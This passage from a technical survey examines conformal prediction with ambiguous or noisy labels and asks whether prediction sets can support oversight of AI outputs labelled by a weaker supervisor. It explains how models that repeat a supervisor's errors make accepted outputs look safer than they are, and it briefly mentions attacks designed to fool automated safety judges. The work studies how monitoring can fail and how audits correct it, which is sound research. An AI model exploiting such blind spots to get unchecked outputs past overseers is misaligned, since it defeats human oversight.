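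A method given only W cannot determine which member is the true label. To guarantee coverage in every case, its prediction sets must cover the true label often enough even if it is always the member they include least often. Cauchois and colleagues show that if every W has at least L labels, prediction sets guaranteed to cover the true label with probability at least 1 − α must contain at least L(1 − α) labels on average. With five labels in each W and a 90% target, the average is at least 4.5 labels.

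They therefore propose a weaker goal, that the prediction set should share at least one label with W:

P(C(X) ∩ W ≠ ∅) ≥ 1 − α.

Each calibration example's score is now the lowest score of any label in its W, and the threshold is the usual quantile of these scores. The prediction set overlaps W exactly when the lowest score in W is at or below the threshold, so the rank argument proves the guarantee. Using the highest score in W instead would make the set contain all of W, and therefore the true label, with probability at least 1 − α. Cauchois and colleagues' results imply that, when the calibration set is large, methods that include labels without randomisation can generally guarantee coverage of the true label only if their prediction sets contain all of W this often.

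In a simulation with ten classes and a 95% target, calibrating for the weaker goal shrank the prediction sets by up to a factor of three, but coverage of the true label fell well below 95% when the labels were hard to predict. Another test involved ranking search results, with each simulated user revealing only the first few places of the correct ranking. With more than eight documents, calibrating on full rankings gave sets of at least 100 possible rankings. Most sets calibrated on the partial rankings were smaller, but with many documents they almost never contained the full correct ranking. Cauchois and colleagues consider this acceptable because the order of irrelevant documents hardly matters.

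The weaker goal suits tasks in which any compatible answer will do. It is too weak for a diagnosis, where the set {psoriasis} would count as a success for a patient with eczema. It is also too weak for the comment that splits annotators 6 to 4, because any non-empty prediction set succeeds if W contains every label that someone chose.

### Covering the whole distribution

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) builds such sets by treating the distribution of annotators' labels, λ, as the prediction target. The score is a distance, such as total variation, between λ and the model's prediction. Calibration sets a threshold in the usual way, and the output contains every distribution whose distance from the prediction is at most that threshold. By the rank argument,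 the output contains the test input's λ with probability at least 1 − α.

With two labels, total variation distance is the difference between the shares. If the model predicts that 70% of people would call a comment offensive and the threshold is 0.15, the credal set runs from 55% to 85% and includes the true share of 60%.

Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. When they used 500 pairs for calibration, average coverage was at or above the target.

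A panel's distribution, λ̃, only approximates the population's, λ. To correct for this, Javanmardi and colleagues assume that at every input the scores of λ and λ̃ differ by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The user then calibrates at error level

α̃ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ)

and adds ε to the resulting threshold q. The enlarged credal set contains λ with probability at least 1 − α. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the user calibrates at 94.7% instead of 90%.

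A smaller change in the level is enough. Because λ is fixed once the input is known, wherever λ scores above q + ε, λ̃ scores above q with probability at least 1 − δ. The user can therefore set the error level to α(1 − δ), as with labels that are correct with probability at least r at every input. In the example, this means calibrating at 90.5%.

Adding ε to the threshold widens the ranges much more. For two labels and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives ε = 0.43 for ten annotators and 0.14 for 100. If the uncorrected threshold is still 0.15, the range of 55% to 85% widens to 12% to 100% with ten annotators, and to 41% to 99% with 100. Covering the whole distribution therefore takes many more annotators per input than covering a random annotator's label, which takes only one.

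The correction may often be unnecessary. In simulations, Javanmardi and colleagues replaced each true distribution with the shares among 1, 5, 10 or 100 sampled labels. Uncorrected credal sets still reached the target coverage of the true distributions in almost every setting, even with one label per input, because sampling error raised the calibration scores. But this effect does not protect against a habit that annotators share, as the astronomers did, and adding more such annotators would not bring λ̃ closer to the spread of opinion without that habit. Javanmardi and colleagues leave the choice of ε and δ as an open problem.

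Users who need labels can convert a credal set into a prediction set. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) does this by choosing the smallest set of labels that has probability at least 1 − β under every distribution in the credal set. Aggregated coverage is then at least (1 − α)(1 − β), or 90.25% if α and β are both 5%. The comment with a range of 55% to 85% needs both labels in its prediction set, because {offensive} might have a probability of only 55%.

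Caprio and colleagues tested this on skin cases with three levels of risk, on three classes of CIFAR-10H and on simulated data. Coverage was above the target, and the sets were usually smaller than those from an earlier conversion method by Stutz and colleagues. The method assumes the annotators' distributions are accurate. Caprio and colleagues also examined two skin cases in detail. In both, the experts had disagreed, but the credal sets were wide enough to include complete agreement on "medium" risk.

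## Can these sets support oversight when the labels come from a weaker supervisor?

People increasingly ask AI systems for work that they cannot fully check. Conformal prediction could help them decide what to check. A fallible supervisor, such as a hurried person or a smaller model, labels a calibration set, and the threshold from that set is used to build prediction sets for the system's later outputs. An overseer accepts an output if its prediction set contains one label and sends the rest to a more careful reviewer. *Careful Judge* (2026) applies this rule to decisions shared between a model and people. If the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, the set contains only the model's answer. Otherwise it contains every label, and a person decides.

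To support oversight, the sets must cover the true label at the target rate even though the weaker supervisor's labels determined the threshold. The accepted outputs must also be right often enough, which is a stricter requirement. With two classes, a set containing both labels always covers the true one, so all the misses are among the accepted outputs. If the sets cover 90% of true labels and the overseer accepts two thirds of the outputs, 15% of the accepted ones are wrong. Later outputs must also resemble the calibration examples, and the reviewer must recognise errors in the outputs sent for review.

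### A supervisor with consistent errors

Suppose a supervisor always gives the same answer to the same input and is right on 85% of inputs. There are two classes, the target coverage is 90%, and the calibration set is large. Whenever a prediction set would be empty, the system returns the model's top label.

A model that has learned to copy the supervisor's labels, including the errors, gives the supervisor's label a nonconformity score near zero on every input, so the threshold is also near zero and every set contains only that label. If the supervisor is right 85% of the time, the sets cover nearly 100% of the recorded labels but only 85% of the true ones. Because each set contains a single label, the overseer accepts every output, including the 15% that are wrong.

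Suppose the model's top label is always right. Single-label sets then contain the supervisor's answer on only 85% of inputs. To reach 90%, calibration must raise the threshold until the sets also cover a third of the supervisor's mistakes. If those mistakes are spread evenly across the model's scores, a third of all inputs get both labels. Clean coverage is 100%, and the reviewer spends time on outputs that were already correct.

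The table adds two cases in between. In every row, the model makes no mistakes of its own but repeats some of the supervisor's.

| Supervisor's errors that the model repeats | Model agrees with supervisor | Inputs with both labels | Noisy coverage | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 33% | 90% | 100% |
| One third | 90% | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| Two thirds | 95% | 0% | 95% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 0% | 100% | 85% |

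Going down the table, clean coverage gets worse, but agreement rises and the review workload falls, so the system looks better to an overseer who has only the supervisor's labels.

A short identity explains the pattern. Among accepted outputs, call the share on which the model and the supervisor disagree the apparent error rate. With two classes, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so

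true error rate − apparent error rate = P(both wrong) − P(only the supervisor wrong).

The supervisor's labels therefore make accepted outputs look safer than they are when the model repeats more than half of the supervisor's errors on those outputs. With more than two classes, the same identity holds if "both wrong" means that the model and the supervisor give the same wrong label.

The overseer cannot tell from the supervisor's labels whether the sets' coverage of true labels is above or below the target, even knowing that the supervisor is right 85% of the time. A model that agrees with the supervisor on 85% of inputs could always be right. It could also be right on only 70% of inputs, if it repeats all the supervisor's errors and makes as many of its own. If errors fall evenly across the scores, the same sets cover 100% of true labels in the first case and 80% in the second.

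The earlier guarantees do not help here. The result for two classes with equal error rates requires an error rate below one half at every input, but this supervisor's error rate is 100% on the inputs it gets wrong. For the same reason, the lower limit r on the chance of a correct label is zero. Subtracting the share of wrong labels from α also fails, because that share is 15% and α is only 10%.

### Do models repeat their supervisors' errors?

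A model can learn its supervisor's errors when they are consistent. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts how Burns and colleagues studied this risk in 2023 by training strong models on weaker models' labels. A GPT-4-level model trained only on a GPT-2-level model's labels recovered much of the performance gap between the two. One later explanation is that training stops before the strong model learns all of the weak model's errors. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats a warning from Burns and colleagues that a strong model may imitate errors that are easy to learn. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on weak labels does not lead to the right answer even with unlimited data.

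Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how much a student copies its supervisor in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and averaged the results over 15 language tasks. The supervisors were right 79.2% of the time. Training on their labels raised the students' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, while training on true labels raised it to 86.3%.

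On test inputs where the supervisor was wrong but a student trained on true labels was right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time. This figure excludes inputs that even the student trained on true labels got wrong, where shared errors are more likely. Students gained less when they and their supervisors made similar mistakes before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy.

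Models can share errors even when neither trained the other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. For one pair from different developers, with no publicly known connection, the figure was 99.87%. More accurate models had more similar errors, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models.

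Kim and colleagues then graded each model against the answers of another model, the judge, as an overseer with model-generated labels would. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The second result is encouraging for weak supervisors, because it means the judge marked a stronger model's correct answers wrong more often than it gave the same wrong answer. It may not hold for a model trained on the judge's labels, or for the subset of outputs that an overseer would accept.

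Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined that subset more closely. They asked 15 models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, whether claims in five datasets were true. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The measured ρ averaged 0.25 after adjustment for the models' tendency to answer "yes". At that value, if the supervisor accepts 15% of false claims and the model accepts 10%, the formula implies that both accept 4.2% of false claims and the supervisor alone accepts 10.8%. Shared errors would outnumber those made by the supervisor alone only if ρ exceeded 0.56.

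Agreement is still weak evidence that a claim is true. On three of the datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Some of these errors can be detected without labels. For example, a model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. This check certified that at least 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers cannot reveal such errors.

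Choosing a supervisor from another model family helps little. In tests that read the models' internal activations instead of their answers, the correlation between models with one method was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Adding supervisors also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine language-model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

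Confident errors matter most because they get single-label sets. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors made by a different kind of judge. A human supervisor may also share the model's errors, particularly after seeing its answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found it hard to give useful help to people who could see the output of a mostly correct AI system. It therefore seems wise to collect calibration labels before the supervisor sees the model's output.

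### Open-ended answers and labels written by models

A biography or a medical explanation has no fixed list of possible labels, so one solution is to sample several answers from the model and build the set from those. If the model never produces a right answer for 15% of questions, coverage cannot exceed 85%. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reports such a cap, along with near-perfect coverage on the questions that the agent could solve.

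Conformal factuality instead splits an answer into claims and deletes the doubtful ones. In *Calibration Is Not Verification*, Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026) score each claim by how little support it gets from several models. For calibration answer i, let Tᵢ be the lowest score of any unsupported claim, or 1 if there are none. The threshold is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest Tᵢ, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the system keeps the claims that score below it. By the usual rank argument, the probability that a new answer keeps no unsupported claim is at least 1 − α.

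"Unsupported" here means unsupported according to the calibration labels, so whether the guarantee holds depends on the direction of any labelling errors. If the labeller never accepts an unsupported claim, the guarantee holds however many true claims the labeller rejects. Wrong rejections only add claims to the set whose lowest score is Tᵢ, so each Tᵢ stays the same or falls, and so does the threshold. Missing an unsupported claim can raise Tᵢ and the threshold. For example, if an answer contains two unsupported claims with scores of 0.1 and 0.6, a labeller who misses the first raises Tᵢ from 0.1 to 0.6. When the score measures agreement between models, a false belief that many models share gets a low score, and a labelling model is probably more likely to miss it.

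Even when the guarantee holds, most of the content of the answers may be removed. On biographies, Rahali and colleagues met all six targets but kept only 1.7% to 9.8% of the supported claims and left 30% to 75% of the answers empty. On medical questions with a 90% target, they kept 37% of the supported claims, and 89.8% of the answers contained no unsupported claims.

Many experiments of this kind take their "true" labels from other models. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) does this for two of its three datasets, while experts checked the third. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgments on 40 claims. In most disagreements, GPT-4o had rejected a correct claim. That is the safe kind of error, but 40 claims are too few to rule out dangerous ones.

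*IntroConformal* (2026) applies a related method to models that describe images and tests it with wrong labels. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels for two of the three tasks, and a person who reviewed 372 of them agreed with 86%. In a separate test with a target of at most 10% faulty responses, the experimenters flipped calibration labels at random. The table shows the results, measured against the original labels.

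| Labels flipped | Responses with a false claim | Responses withheld entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 77% |

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) found the same pattern with language models that judge which of two responses is better. Its method lets the judge abstain and controls the error rate among the verdicts it does give. With human labels and a 10% limit, a judge with 14 billion parameters gave verdicts on 51% of one benchmark and was wrong on 9.8% of those. With 5% of the calibration labels flipped, it was wrong on 5.3% of its verdicts. This is close to the theoretical prediction of 5.6%, because if the true error rate is e, random flips at rate f make the measured rate e(1 − 2f) + f, which for f = 5% reaches the 10% limit at e = 5.6%. With 10% of the labels flipped, the judge gave verdicts on 14% of cases,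 and with 15% flipped, it gave almost none.

Random label flips are independent of the model's answers, so they mostly create disagreement and make the system more conservative. Neither experiment tested errors that the model and the labeller share. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that systematic annotation bias could make the threshold too permissive.

There is little direct evidence on the whole proposal. The labelling models in *IntroConformal* were stronger than most or all of the models they labelled, and Badshah and colleagues used human labels. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) flags uncertain cases for human review but does not carry out the review. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* adds that it remains unclear how useful prediction sets are for human decisions, even when the coverage guarantee holds.

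Sets can also be valid but too large to help decide which cases need review. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges scored summaries on a five-point scale, with human scores as the standard. All 16 combinations of judge and criterion met the 90% coverage target. For fluency and consistency, however, the average set contained between 4.5 and 5 of the five scores, so almost every summary would have gone to a reviewer.

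### Adding a few trusted labels

Expert labels can protect against shared errors because they do not depend on the supervisor. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) combines cheap AI labels with costly expert ones so that, with high probability, at most a chosen share of a dataset is wrong. An overseer could pair this with the earlier rank correction for altered labels, which makes no assumption about where the errors fall. If, with 99% probability, at most 20 of 1,000 calibration labels are wrong, then using the 921st smallest score as the threshold for a 90% target gives clean coverage of at least 89%, even if the model shares all of those errors. The guarantee is one percentage point below the target because there is up to a 1% chance that more than 20 labels are wrong.

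*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that accepts AI labels only where it can keep the share of wrong labels below a limit. The method also works for open-ended tasks. Experts would still have to label the remaining examples. Leaving those examples out could lower the threshold too far, as deleting suspicious labels did.

Another option is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small trusted sample to correct the bias in estimates from many model-generated labels. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that treating such labels as true can bias the results significantly. Prediction-powered inference applied to coverage resembles the earlier audit that combined a few rechecked labels with a large noisy set.

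When the model has copied the supervisor, 200 trusted labels would be enough to reveal the problem. The estimate of clean coverage would be about 85%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while coverage measured against the supervisor's labels would be nearly 100%. Adding the supervisor's labels to the estimate would not make it more precise, however many the overseer collects, because the model already predicts all of them.

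Model-generated labels may be more useful for adapting the thresholds to different inputs. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses them this way, alongside a few trusted labels, and keeps the usual marginal guarantee.

### Rare and dangerous outputs

As in the screening example, prediction sets can meet an average coverage target and still fail on a rare class. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, coverage can reach 99.9% even if the sets omit the correct label for every dangerous output.

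Separate thresholds for known groups reduce differences in coverage between them. For a 95% target, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* reports that coverage with a single threshold ranged from 90.6% for landmarks to 97.8% for inventions. With a threshold for each topic, coverage for every topic was within about one percentage point of the target.

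Dangerous outputs are harder to handle because they are rare. A 99% target for one class requires at least 99 labelled examples of that class. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, an expert would have to read about 99,000 random outputs to find that many. A team could provoke dangerous outputs, but the guarantee would then apply only to outputs like the ones the team provoked.

The weaker supervisor cannot supply these examples alone. If it never recognises some kind of danger, the class that sets the threshold contains no examples of it, as with the subtle unsafe messages that reviewers missed. Experts must therefore also check outputs that the supervisor approved.

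Gorbett and colleagues tested a way to choose which claims to review. They trained a classifier on two models' internal activations to rank the claims that both models had accepted. Across datasets, 31% to 48% of the claims in the top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. The ranking was much less accurate on datasets not used in training. A sample chosen this way helps reviewers find errors, but it does not represent ordinary outputs, so using it to set a threshold requires weights.

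### When tasks change after calibration

A threshold may stop working when the tasks get harder. Badshah and colleagues calibrated judges on one benchmark and tested them on another, with a 10% limit on errors. Moving from an easier benchmark to harder ones raised the error rate to as much as 20%. In the other direction, the error rate was 3.5% to 6.7%, but the judges abstained more than necessary. Both benchmarks had human labels, so any label noise would be an additional problem.

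Continuing to check some outputs after deployment can correct for drift. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two thresholds on a weaker verifier's score. The system accepts high-scoring outputs, rejects low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a stronger verifier. It also sends a few high- and low-scoring outputs at random, because it would otherwise never detect mistakes among them.

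In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) have a human auditor review every AI decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and each of the others with a small probability γ. They aim to let at most a share α of the AI system's errors escape review. For α = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and step size η, an error found in a random check raises the threshold by 8η, and an error found in a routine review lowers it by 0.1η. Random checks count for more because each error they find represents about ten among the decisions above the threshold.

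The share of errors that escape is then within (1/η + 1/γ)/N of α, where N is the expected number of errors so far. This holds without assumptions about the data, so the tasks can change in any way. With η = 0.1, the bound is two percentage points after 1,000 errors but 40 points after 50, so it is too loose to be informative when failures are rare. A variant limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions and gives a useful guarantee sooner, but that average can again hide rare, dangerous errors.

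Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on detecting harmful language model responses. GPT-5.4 judged each response eight times, and the share of "safe" votes served as the confidence score. On a benchmark of 7,040 responses, 30% of them unsafe, the share of unsafe responses that escaped review stayed close to the target. On a second benchmark, which includes attacks designed to fool automated judges, that share slightly exceeded the target for two of the three methods.

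In this arrangement, the weak judge only determines which cases people review, and the human verdicts adjust the threshold. Errors that the AI system and the judge share then lead to extra reviews instead of breaking the guarantee. But Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always right. If the auditor shares the system's errors, as the supervisor in the 85% example does, the auditor finds no errors and the threshold never changes.
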